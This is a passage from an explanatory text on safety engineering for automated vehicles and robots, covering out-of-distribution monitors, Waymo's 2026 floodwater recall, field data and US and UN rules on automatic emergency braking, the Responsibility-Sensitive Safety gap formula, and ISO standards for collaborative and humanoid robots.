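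A monitor that scores well in tests can still raise too many false alarms to be useful on the road. For example, a monitor that catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary images would raise about 360 false alarms an hour at ten images a second. Requiring five alarms in a row would remove nearly all of them if they were independent. However, false alarms are correlated, as misses are, because something odd but harmless, such as an unusual billboard, stays in view for several seconds.

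Suppose engineers reduce false alarms to one in every 100 approaches to a pedestrian, and one approach in 10,000 involves something unfamiliar. In 10,000 approaches, the monitor will raise about 100 false alarms and one real one. Emergency braking at every alarm would endanger the drivers behind about 100 times for each real hazard. Easing off the accelerator has little downside and may be worth doing every time.

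Detection also has limits. In the middle case of the earlier table, the car missed one pedestrian in 2,000. A monitor that caught 95 per cent of those misses in time would reduce the rate to one in 40,000, which is still 25 times the target. Even 95 per cent is optimistic, because the network can get a scene wrong although it resembles the training data. The monitor may therefore not flag a scene with a pedestrian in a dark coat. Comparing different kinds of sensor seems more promising for this case, because a laser scanner supplies its own light instead of relying on the street lamp.

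### One network for the whole task

Many driving systems use separate modules to detect objects, predict their movement and plan a path. In *end-to-end* driving, developers train one large network to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and speed commands. Tesla and the British company Wayve have both built systems based on this approach.

There is a serious safety argument for end-to-end networks. Interfaces between modules lose information. A detector that passes on a box labelled "pedestrian" may omit that the person is looking at her phone and leaning towards the road. An end-to-end network can learn to slow down for such cues without anyone having listed them. Much of SOTIF concerns gaps in specifications, and a system that learns from millions of hours of human driving depends less on engineers foreseeing every situation.

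It is hard to show that a purely end-to-end network works. With separate modules, engineers can test the detector on its own, set it a target such as one miss in a million, and trace an accident to the module that caused it. An end-to-end network has no intermediate result to apply that target to, so most of the evidence has to come from testing the whole vehicle, where dangerous events are rare. Retraining to fix one behaviour may also change others, in which case the old test results are little evidence of how the retrained network behaves. Learning from human driving doesn't solve the problem of rare conditions, because they are rare in the recordings too.

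Developers can have an end-to-end driving network output the objects it detects alongside its path. This helps with testing, but the network may list a pedestrian correctly and still output a path that doesn't account for her. An independent checker with its own sensors addresses the danger more directly and makes end-to-end driving a defensible choice. If the network is the only protection, there is a strong reason to keep a human watching, because nothing between camera and steering can be inspected.

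### Waymo and standing water

In 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had to deal with flooded roads, a triggering condition familiar to human drivers. On 4 April one of its cars, which was empty, got stuck in high water in San Antonio, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). On 20 April another empty car drove onto a flooded road in the same city, and Salado Creek swept it away.

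Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) starts with the second incident. On a road with a 40 mph speed limit, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo described the defect in the same terms, saying that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

The car had therefore noticed the hazard but responded too weakly. The recall report does not give a cause. The software may have had no rule to stop for such water, which would be a gap in the specification. Or it may have had a sensible rule but been unable to judge the depth, since a sheet of water hides the road beneath it. Adding a rule would be much easier than making the car estimate depth correctly.

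On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. It owned all 3,791 affected cars, so it could apply the limits to the whole fleet at once. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it submitted the report on 6 May, and NHTSA told it to describe the remedy in an amended report once it had one.

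In SOTIF terms this was a functional restriction. It left the insufficiency in place and tried to keep the cars away from the triggering condition, which only works if the company knows where the condition will occur. Waymo didn't know on 20 May, when a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta and an empty Waymo car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert. *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that, according to Waymo's statement to FOX 5 Atlanta, the company's own operational triggers had not yet taken effect either.

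A passenger's experience that day suggests the recall had defined the problem too narrowly. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how Rachael Knudsen, a journalist, got stuck three times on one trip. Her car first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park. It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with the deeper water. A customer service agent had to reverse it out twice.

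The first event happened in a car park, so it fell outside the defect Waymo had reported, which was limited to higher-speed roads. As in the Cruise crash, the danger came from pulling over. The second event looks like a different insufficiency from the one in San Antonio, because the car entered the water at normal speed and so had probably not recognised it at all. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about flooding not caused by bad weather, such as from a burst water main, where weather alerts would not help.

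Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Some of these cities reopened within days. This restriction was much blunter, but it did not require the company to predict which street would flood. Meanwhile, Waymo worked on software changes that included alerts that respond faster to changing weather, better detection of floodwater and adjusted navigation, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). These changes address both the gap in the restrictions and the cars' own behaviour.

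Waymo resumed passenger rides in San Antonio in September and opened the service to everyone there on 14 October. *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) reports that Waymo considered the problem fixed by then. On 18 November a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, where several cars could not get through and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The traffic jams alone would not prove that the fix had failed, because a car that stops at the edge of the water and blocks a street is far less dangerous than one that drives into a creek. But Waymo had to suspend the service again, seven months after it first gave its cars instructions to avoid floods.

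## Automatic braking and safe-distance rules

Waymo's restrictions were meant to keep its cars away from floodwater, whereas automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts in the last two or three seconds before a collision. Nearly all new cars in the United States now have AEB, so there is far more evidence from real crashes about it than about any driverless system.

### From detection to full braking

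Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a stationary car in its lane. The moving car's camera, radar or both detect an object ahead. The software then *tracks* the object by combining several measurements to estimate its position, its speed and whether it is in the car's path. Tracking also removes many false detections, because a reflection that appears in only one frame does not form a track.

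The software uses the track to calculate the *time to collision*, which is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. At a closing speed of 50 km/h and a distance of 35 metres, it is 2.5 seconds. The car responds more strongly as this time shrinks. Manufacturers choose their own thresholds, but a plausible sequence is a warning at 2.5 seconds, partial braking at 1.7 seconds and full braking at 1.2 seconds. Partial braking slows the car, and the jolt may alert a driver who missed the warning.

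Whether the car stops in time depends on its speed, the system's delay and the grip of the tyres. The table assumes a half-second delay between the software's decision to brake and full braking force. It also assumes that the car then slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total | Time to collision when braking must begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
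| 50 km/h | 7 m | 14 m | 21 m | 1.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 14 m | 55 m | 69 m | 2.5 s |

Doubling a car's speed doubles the distance it travels before braking begins but quadruples the distance it then needs to stop. If the faster car's software commands braking only when the obstacle is 50 metres away, the car hits it at about 59 km/h.

### Why the brakes come on late

A driver can also avoid the stationary car by steering around it. Moving two metres sideways takes about 0.9 seconds at a firm sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², whatever the car's speed. At 100 km/h, AEB has to start braking 2.5 seconds before impact to prevent a collision, but the driver can wait another 1.6 seconds and still steer clear. During that time, the software often can't distinguish a driver who has missed the stationary car from one who is about to steer around it. At 50 km/h, this period lasts only about 0.6 seconds.

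Drivers routinely approach slower cars and nearly always brake or steer in time, so an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system that intervened early would mostly interrupt drivers who had the situation under control. Braking hard for no reason may also make the car the cause of a crash, while a crash that AEB brakes too late to prevent is still the driver's fault. Engineers therefore long designed AEB to act late and accepted that it would often make a collision less severe instead of preventing it.

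In 2016, 20 manufacturers in the United States voluntarily pledged to make automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard. According to ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB*, a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both tests. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph removes nearly two thirds of the impact energy, but the cars still collide. By the time the last of the 20 manufacturers met the pledge in 2026, most systems performed much better than it required.

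False braking is a problem. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers have complained of AEB reacting to the shadows of overpasses and to guardrails on bends. NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks in 2023 after 18 complaints, some about trucks that came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Deciding how early AEB should brake requires the rate of false braking per million kilometres, which complaints do not provide.

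### How many crashes AEB prevents

The largest field study is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a data-sharing partnership between car manufacturers and NHTSA. The research organisation MITRE runs it and did the analysis. The study matched equipment records for 98 million cars (model years 2015 to 2023) with police crash reports from 16 states.

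The researchers did not know how far each car had driven, so they used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a measure of exposure. These crashes become more frequent the more a car drives in traffic, but AEB should have little effect on them. For example, if for every 100 times they are hit from behind, cars without AEB run into others 100 times and cars with AEB only 51 times, AEB is 49 per cent effective. The researchers also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

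| Crash type | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| The same, with moderate or worse injuries | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| The same, with serious or fatal injuries | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Crashes into pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users, with any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| The same, with serious or fatal injuries | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

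The interval in the first row is narrow because the sample is large, but it does not account for errors in the method. PARTS knew which cars had left the factory with AEB but not whether the driver had switched it off, which probably makes the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high if AEB stopped cars so abruptly that others hit them more often, because this would increase the number of comparison crashes and make AEB look better than it is. PARTS cites a separate comparison based on mileage in support of its method. The effect is also so large that neither problem is likely to overturn it.

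AEB reduced rear-end crashes by about 46 per cent in cars from 2015 to 2017 and by about 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023. It was less effective in the dark, in bad weather and on bends. According to PARTS, its smaller effect on the most serious crashes may be due to very high speeds and impaired drivers. *Effectiveness of low speed autonomous emergency braking in real-world rear-end crashes* (Fildes et al., 2015) pooled data from several European countries and Australia, with support from the European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP, and found that low-speed AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 38 per cent.

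The results for pedestrians are much weaker, and the sources disagree on them. *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS* (Smith, 2025) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found a 27 per cent reduction overall but almost none at night, when most pedestrian crashes happen. PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, which may explain part of the disagreement. It found no clear difference between day and night for pedestrian AEB, but says its sample may have been too small to detect one.

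IIHS also tested three 2023 models at 25 mph in the dark. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit most of the pedestrian dummies. Both slowed for a dummy in black but hit one wearing reflective strips, which are meant to help drivers see people, without slowing. A Subaru Forester hit the dummy in only one test, in which the dummy also wore reflective clothing. IIHS could only speculate that the moving strips had interfered with the sensors. In SOTIF terms, reflective clothing was a triggering condition that few engineers would have anticipated.

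Junctions are also difficult for automatic braking. CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026) describes tests of four 2026 models that the American motoring organisation AAA published in November 2026. All four avoided every collision in a standard left-turn test, but only a Tesla Model Y avoided a vehicle that turned into its path. A Hyundai Tucson failed to respond when it turned left without its indicator on, possibly because its software uses the indicator to tell that the driver intends to turn.

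### What the US and UN rules require

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted FMVSS 127, a safety standard that requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and light trucks. UN Regulation 152 applies in the European Union, Japan and other countries that have adopted it. The two rules differ greatly in how hard they are to meet.

| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Must avoid hitting the car ahead | At up to 62 mph (100 km/h) | At up to about 40 km/h if that car is stationary |
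| Must brake, even if it cannot avoid the collision | At up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for vehicles and 45 mph (72 km/h) for pedestrians | At up to 60 km/h |
| Pedestrian tests | Daylight and darkness | Daylight |
| Applies from | September 2029 for major manufacturers, with a proposal to move this to September 2031 | In the EU, to all new cars since July 2024, and since July 2026 also for pedestrians and cyclists |

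The braking distance at 100 km/h is more than six times that at 40 km/h, so a car that meets UN Regulation 152 may not meet the American rule. The UN regulation lets the driver interrupt automatic braking with a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor.

The 2029 US compliance date for FMVSS 127 is uncertain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' association, sued over the standard in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold while the government reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed a two-year delay, which would also move the deadline for small-volume manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although the title of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by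 Two Years*, suggests that the decision is final.

According to NHTSA, preliminary tests showed that 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the Alliance calls the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology and predicts erratic braking. The stopping-distance example partly supports this objection, since at 100 km/h a system has to start braking while the driver still has plenty of time to steer. Better sensors would help the system detect a stationary car earlier but would not reveal what the driver was about to do.

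Delay would also postpone the standard's benefits, which NHTSA had estimated at no fewer than 360 lives saved and 24,000 injuries prevented a year once it was in force. The agency is now asking for data on false braking, which could show whether the 62 mph requirement is the problem or whether manufacturers just need more time. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that finds the delay "particularly confounding" because the same government is speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

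### A formula for the safe distance

Time to collision doesn't reveal every danger. If two cars drive five metres apart, both at 108 km/h, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, yet if the front car brakes hard, the rear car will almost certainly hit it.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) addresses this case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The idea is to keep a gap large enough for the rear car to stop even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably can. A similar calculation determines how close a person may come to a moving robot arm. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum gap *d* is:

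d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| u | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during its response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Least braking that the rear car applies after that | 6 m/s² |
| B | Greatest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

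The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, on the pessimistic assumption that it is still accelerating. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's. In the example, the gap is 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.25, or about 39 metres. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.

Once the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must carry out what RSS calls the *proper response*. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time and must then brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again. RSS has corresponding rules for sideways distance, oncoming traffic and junctions. A developer can build these rules into the path planner or use them in a separate checker that blocks unsafe commands.

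RSS mathematically guarantees that a car that starts with a safe gap and always responds properly will not hit the car in front, provided that the front car never brakes harder than *B*, the rear car can brake by *b* within its response time, and the rear car measures the gap and both speeds correctly. If all road users followed the rules under these conditions, they would not collide with each other. If only one car follows RSS, it can still be in a crash, for example when someone runs into it at a red light. RSS only ensures that the car does not cause a crash, as the rules define cause, which is why its name includes "responsibility".

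### Where the guarantee can fail

The safe gap depends heavily on the assumed braking limits. If worn tyres or a heavy load reduce the rear car's braking from 6 to 4 m/s², the gap in the example grows from 39 to 79 metres. If the front car crashes into a stationary lorry, it stops much faster than brakes could stop it, so the guarantee no longer applies. Supporters of RSS reply that developers can adjust the values to the weather and the load, and that some limit is unavoidable because a car prepared for every possible event could never drive. This is a fair reply, but the car then also needs an estimate of how slippery the road is.

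Cautious values also reduce traffic flow. With cars five metres long, a motorway lane at 108 km/h could carry about 2,450 cars an hour at gaps of 39 metres but only about 1,280 at 79 metres. Other drivers would also keep moving into the longer gaps. However, a quicker response shortens the required gap. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, realistic for a surprised human, the gap would have to be 82 metres even with the original braking values. An automated car can therefore follow more closely than a human and still satisfy the rule. When another vehicle cuts in, RSS requires the car behind to restore the gap, but that car is not at fault for losing it.

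The most serious objection to RSS is that it depends on accurate perception. If the car overestimates the speed of the car in front by 2 m/s, it calculates a gap that is almost 8 metres too short. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, it has no distance to put into the formula. Mobileye addresses this by building two perception systems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and laser scanners, so that both would have to miss a pedestrian for the car to miss them. This may work well, but safety then depends on the two systems failing independently, which the RSS proof does not establish.

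Hidden road users are a different problem, because the car has to allow for people no sensor could detect yet. RSS requires assumptions about where they might appear and how fast they might move. Suppose a child could run out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking used earlier, the car can stop in time only if its speed is about 32 km/h or less. If the child could appear 5 metres ahead, the limit falls to 20 km/h. Careful drivers slow down on such streets, but hardly any would pass every parked van at 20 km/h. Somebody has to decide which possibilities the car may ignore, because the formula does not determine this.

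The standard IEEE 2846, *Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022), makes these choices explicit for RSS and other models that serve the same purpose. Foretellix says it defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions about how other road users might behave, such as how hard a car ahead could brake or swerve. The standard lists the quantities for which a developer must make an assumption in a given situation but leaves the values open. A companion document, IEEE 3321, explains how to update the assumptions as a situation develops and how to check that a model used them correctly.

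This lets assessors compare safety claims. If one developer assumes that the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and another assumes 10 m/s², the required gap in the example is 39 metres for the first and 50 metres for the second. An assessor can ask why the assumptions differ and compare both with measurements from real traffic. A badly chosen value is still unsafe even if the developer follows the standard.

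### Backing up a human or a machine

AEB helps human drivers so much partly because it fails for different reasons than they do. The radar still works when a driver looks down at a phone, and reflective strips that confuse the camera make a pedestrian easier for the driver to see. When AEB backs up an ADS, both systems may fail for the same reason.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an ADS makes 100 dangerous errors, of which 80 are failures to detect something and 20 are bad plans based on correct detections. An AEB system with its own sensors and software might prevent 50 of the resulting collisions. If it uses the same detections as the ADS, it cannot respond to the 80 missed detections and prevents perhaps 10 of the other 20 collisions. Its benefit falls from 50 to 10 per cent even though its brakes and braking software are just as good. For the same reason, developers cannot apply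 to a driverless car the 49 per cent figure that PARTS found for human drivers.

AEB brakes late partly because it can't determine whether the driver is about to overtake. An ADS plans the car's movements itself, so it can start slowing gently several seconds before AEB would intervene. How early it starts still depends on how quickly it recognises the hazard, which ordinary brake tests don't measure. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to measure the stopping distance of a car without manual controls from the moment the ADS transmits the electronic braking command. A car that recognises pedestrians too late could therefore still pass the test.

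Concern about false braking can also affect how an ADS is designed. In March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using as a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Uber's software delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted AEB whenever the ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its AEB switched on. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

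## Robots that share space with people

Stopping a robot arm for a false alarm usually interrupts production for only a few seconds, while braking a car for one can cause a crash. Engineers can therefore let the arm stop whenever there is any doubt, and they can also put a fence around it. However, the person at risk is often a worker within reach of the arm, who has much less time to get away than a pedestrian 40 metres ahead of a car.

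This section's example is a robot arm that moves at up to 2 metres per second as it stacks boxes on a pallet. A worker enters its area a few times per shift to remove full pallets and clear jams.

### From the hazard to the performance level

ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, describes the risk assessment. Engineers define what the machine is for and how people might misuse it, list the hazards, estimate how severe and how likely each injury is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they first try to remove the hazard by changing the design, then add guards or protective devices, and only then turn to warnings and training. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes this order compulsory for machinery sold in the European Union from 20 January 2027.

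If a safety function depends on a control system, such as a gate switch that stops the arm, ISO 13849 determines how reliable it must be. Engineers answer three questions, and the answers give the required performance level:

| | The person can usually avoid the harm | The person can hardly avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent exposure | b | c |
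| Serious injury, rare exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent exposure | d | e |

The gate switch needs performance level d because the pallet arm could crush someone's head and, at 2 metres per second, would be hard to dodge, although people are rarely near it. Level d requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is 100 times the ASIL D limit. A failed gate switch hurts somebody only if a person walks in while the arm is moving, whereas a driverless car needs its steering whenever it is driving.

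The question of whether a person can avoid harm resembles controllability in a car, except that the person who must react is the one who could be hurt. If the arm moves slowly enough for a worker to step aside, the required level falls from d to c.

### Stopping the arm and holding the switch

The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways to stop:

- *Category 0* cuts power to the motors at once. The brakes engage, but nothing controls the arm's path while it slows down.
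- *Category 1* brakes the arm under control and cuts the power once it is stationary.
- *Category 2* brakes the arm under control and leaves the power on, so that the motors hold it in position.

A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the pallet arm can resume quickly after a worker has passed. But a software error could restart the arm, so a safety function has to check continuously that it is still stationary. The Machinery Regulation requires this monitoring for any stop that leaves the power on. It also allows the emergency stop button only as a backup to other protection, because someone has to notice the danger and be able to reach the button.

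Fences and gate switches don't protect a technician who teaches the arm new positions, because that often means standing beside it while it moves. During this work, a three-position enabling switch keeps the arm's movement under human control. The European Union requires the mode selector on such a machine to simultaneously disable all other modes, allow dangerous movement only while someone holds a control, restrict that movement to conditions of reduced risk, and prevent anyone from triggering a movement through the machine's sensors.

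For industrial robots, reduced risk usually means a speed of at most 0.25 metres per second. If the technician takes half a second to let go and the arm needs another 0.2 seconds to stop, it travels about 15 centimetres. At 2 metres per second, it would travel a metre before the technician let go. The switch therefore depends on the speed limit. It also protects only people whom its holder is watching, so a second technician inside the fence needs their own switch.

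### What changed in ISO 10218

In collaborative applications, people and a moving robot share a workspace. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 listed four methods for these applications, and a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, supplied most of the detail. The 2025 edition keeps three as methods: *speed and separation monitoring*, *power and force limiting*, and *hand-guided control*, in which a person leads the arm by a handle. The fourth, in which the robot stays still while someone is near, is now a safety function.

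The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". An arm with soft padding and weak motors is still dangerous if it holds a knife, so only the whole application can be safe or unsafe. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* describes the same shift in part 2, which now explicitly covers the robot application, including the tool, the workpiece and the safeguards. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that part 2 also includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, although Machine Design expects the specification to become a separate standard later.

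Part 1, for robot manufacturers, now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Servo Dynamics' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*. According to ANSI, the American standards body, the new edition also divides robots into two classes and includes a test for the maximum force a Class I robot can exert. Class I covers small, slow and weak robots, with a limit of 50 newtons, and the standard accepts less reliable safety functions for them. Both parts now also cover cybersecurity, because an intruder who can change a speed limit can defeat the protection that depends on it.

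### How far away a person must be

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track people around the robot, which slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. The calculation resembles the one for the safe gap between two cars, but assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot until it has stopped. The minimum distance *S* is:

S = h(r + s) + vr + d + C + Z

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
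|---|---|---|
| h | Walking speed of the person | 1.6 m/s |
| r | Reaction time of the sensors and controller | 0.1 s |
| s | Stopping time of the robot | 0.3 s |
| v | Speed of the robot towards the person | 1 m/s |
| d | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | Distance a person can reach before the sensor detects them | 1.1 m |
| Z | Measurement errors for the positions of person and robot | 0.12 m |

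The person walks 0.64 metres during the 0.4 seconds, and the robot moves 0.10 metres before it brakes and 0.15 metres while braking. With the two allowances, the total is about 2.1 metres. *C* is large because the example uses a laser scanner at ankle height, which detects legs but not an arm stretched out in front of them.

With the same braking force, the distance changes with the robot's speed as follows:

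| Robot speed | Person's movement | Robot's movement | Allowances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 1.22 m | 1.5 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 1.22 m | 2.1 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.80 m | 1.22 m | 3.1 m |

Even a very slow robot needs 1.5 metres of separation from people, because most of the distance comes from the person and the sensor. At low speeds, a sensor that also detects hands would save more space than slowing the robot further. The formula does not cover someone who runs or trips towards the robot.

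Putting the sensors on the arm can shorten the protective distance considerably. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that the testing company SGS had certified its MR-1 arm, which has built-in detection of nearby objects, a reach of 0.9 metres and a top speed of 10 metres per second. The company calls it the first fenceless high-speed industrial arm to receive such a certificate and says that all its safety features meet performance level d. The announcement does not give a protective distance. If the arm took 0.1 seconds to react at top speed, it would travel a metre before it began to brake, so it must slow down long before anyone is close. The certificate covers only the arm, so whoever installs it still has to assess the tool and the task.

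### How hard a robot may touch someone

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below limits for each part of the body. The limits in ISO/TS 15066 distinguish between an impact from which the person can recoil and clamping, for example of a hand between the arm and a table. Some of the force limits are:

| Body region | Clamping | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No contact allowed |
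| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No contact allowed |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

Each body region also has a pressure limit, which often matters more. The limit for the back of the hand is about 200 newtons per square centimetre, so a screwdriver tip with an area of 0.1 square centimetres is allowed to press on it with only about 20 newtons.

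The pressure limits come from tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person said it had begun to hurt. The specification uses the 75th percentile of these thresholds, at which about three quarters of the volunteers would already have felt some pain. The force limits come from a literature review. Engineers cannot use either set of limits to determine what is safe for a child or a frail person, and part 2 of the new standard excludes workplaces that the public can access (ISO, 2025).

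Engineers can estimate the permitted speed by treating the body region as a spring. If all the energy of the impact goes into the spring, the peak force is

F = v√(μk), with μ = mM / (m + M)

where *v* is the robot's speed, *k* the stiffness of the body region, and *m* and *M* the effective masses of the body region and the robot. Suppose the robot's effective mass is 12 kilograms. For the chest, with a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, the 280-newton limit permits about 0.6 metres per second. A hand weighs only 0.6 kilograms and gets pushed aside, so the same force permits about 1.35 metres per second, even though a hand is three times as stiff.

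Engineers then check the estimate on the finished cell by driving the robot into a measuring device, whose spring and padded surface imitate the body region, and recording the force and pressure over time. They repeat this wherever contact is plausible. If a measurement exceeds the limit, they slow the robot, round off an edge or put the dangerous spot out of reach. A robot that has to stay below 0.6 metres per second may be too slow to be worth installing, so many arms sold for fenceless work end up behind a fence or a scanner.

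### Robots that fall when the power goes

A two-legged robot falls over if it loses power while standing, so the assumption so far that a robot without power is harmless doesn't hold for it. A category 0 stop therefore causes the kind of accident it is supposed to prevent. The top of a rigid body 1.7 metres tall that falls like a pole is moving at about 7 metres per second when it hits the floor, more than ten times the speed calculated above for contact with the chest. With separation monitoring, the protective distance would also have to include the robot's height.

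The obvious remedy is to make the robot kneel or sit before cutting its power, as in a category 1 stop. This takes a second or two, during which the robot needs working motors, sensors and balance software, and a failure in one of these may be the reason for the stop. A humanoid therefore needs fail-operational design, as a driverless car does, and its balance software becomes part of a safety function. If that function needs level d, the software and its hardware have to meet requirements that hardly anybody knows how to apply to a learned controller. A wide wheeled base avoids the problem and is often the better choice on a flat factory floor.

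Existing standards leave a gap for self-balancing mobile robots in industry. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, ISO 3691-4 on driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 on service robots does not apply in industry. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers any robot that needs active control to stay balanced, however many legs or wheels it has, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public.

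ISO has listed the document as a committee draft, so national experts are still commenting on it and the requirements can change. Carole Franklin of the American trade body A3 says in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved and that publication is planned for about May 2028. The document does not cover homes, shops or robots whose travel an operator controls entirely. According to a guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), none of the five ISO texts it reviewed that are relevant to humanoid and legged robots had been published.

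China is developing its own standards for humanoid robots. Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов* describes a six-part national framework, presented in Beijing in early 2026, that includes a part on safety and ethics. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the industry ministry published a draft guideline in August calling for at least 100 key standards by 2028. The ministry also wants humanoids in regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026, which would put many of them to work before the standards exist.

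*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which dealt with physical safety, including falls and collision avoidance. Fewer addressed cybersecurity or standards.

The public record on injuries is sparse and consists largely of disputed claims. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued the company. He alleged that it had dismissed him after he warned that its humanoids were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false. The lawsuit does not claim that a robot injured anyone. An independent measurement of the robot's impact force would help settle the technical part of the dispute.

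Reports about Tesla show how easily such claims can be wrong. In December 2023, news outlets reported that a robot had injured an engineer at the company's Texas factory in 2021, and some implied that the robot was Optimus, Tesla's humanoid. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that it was an ordinary industrial arm made by Kuka. An injury caused by a fixed arm is evidence about guarding and lockout procedures, not about the safety of humanoids.

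### Mobile robots and learned behaviour

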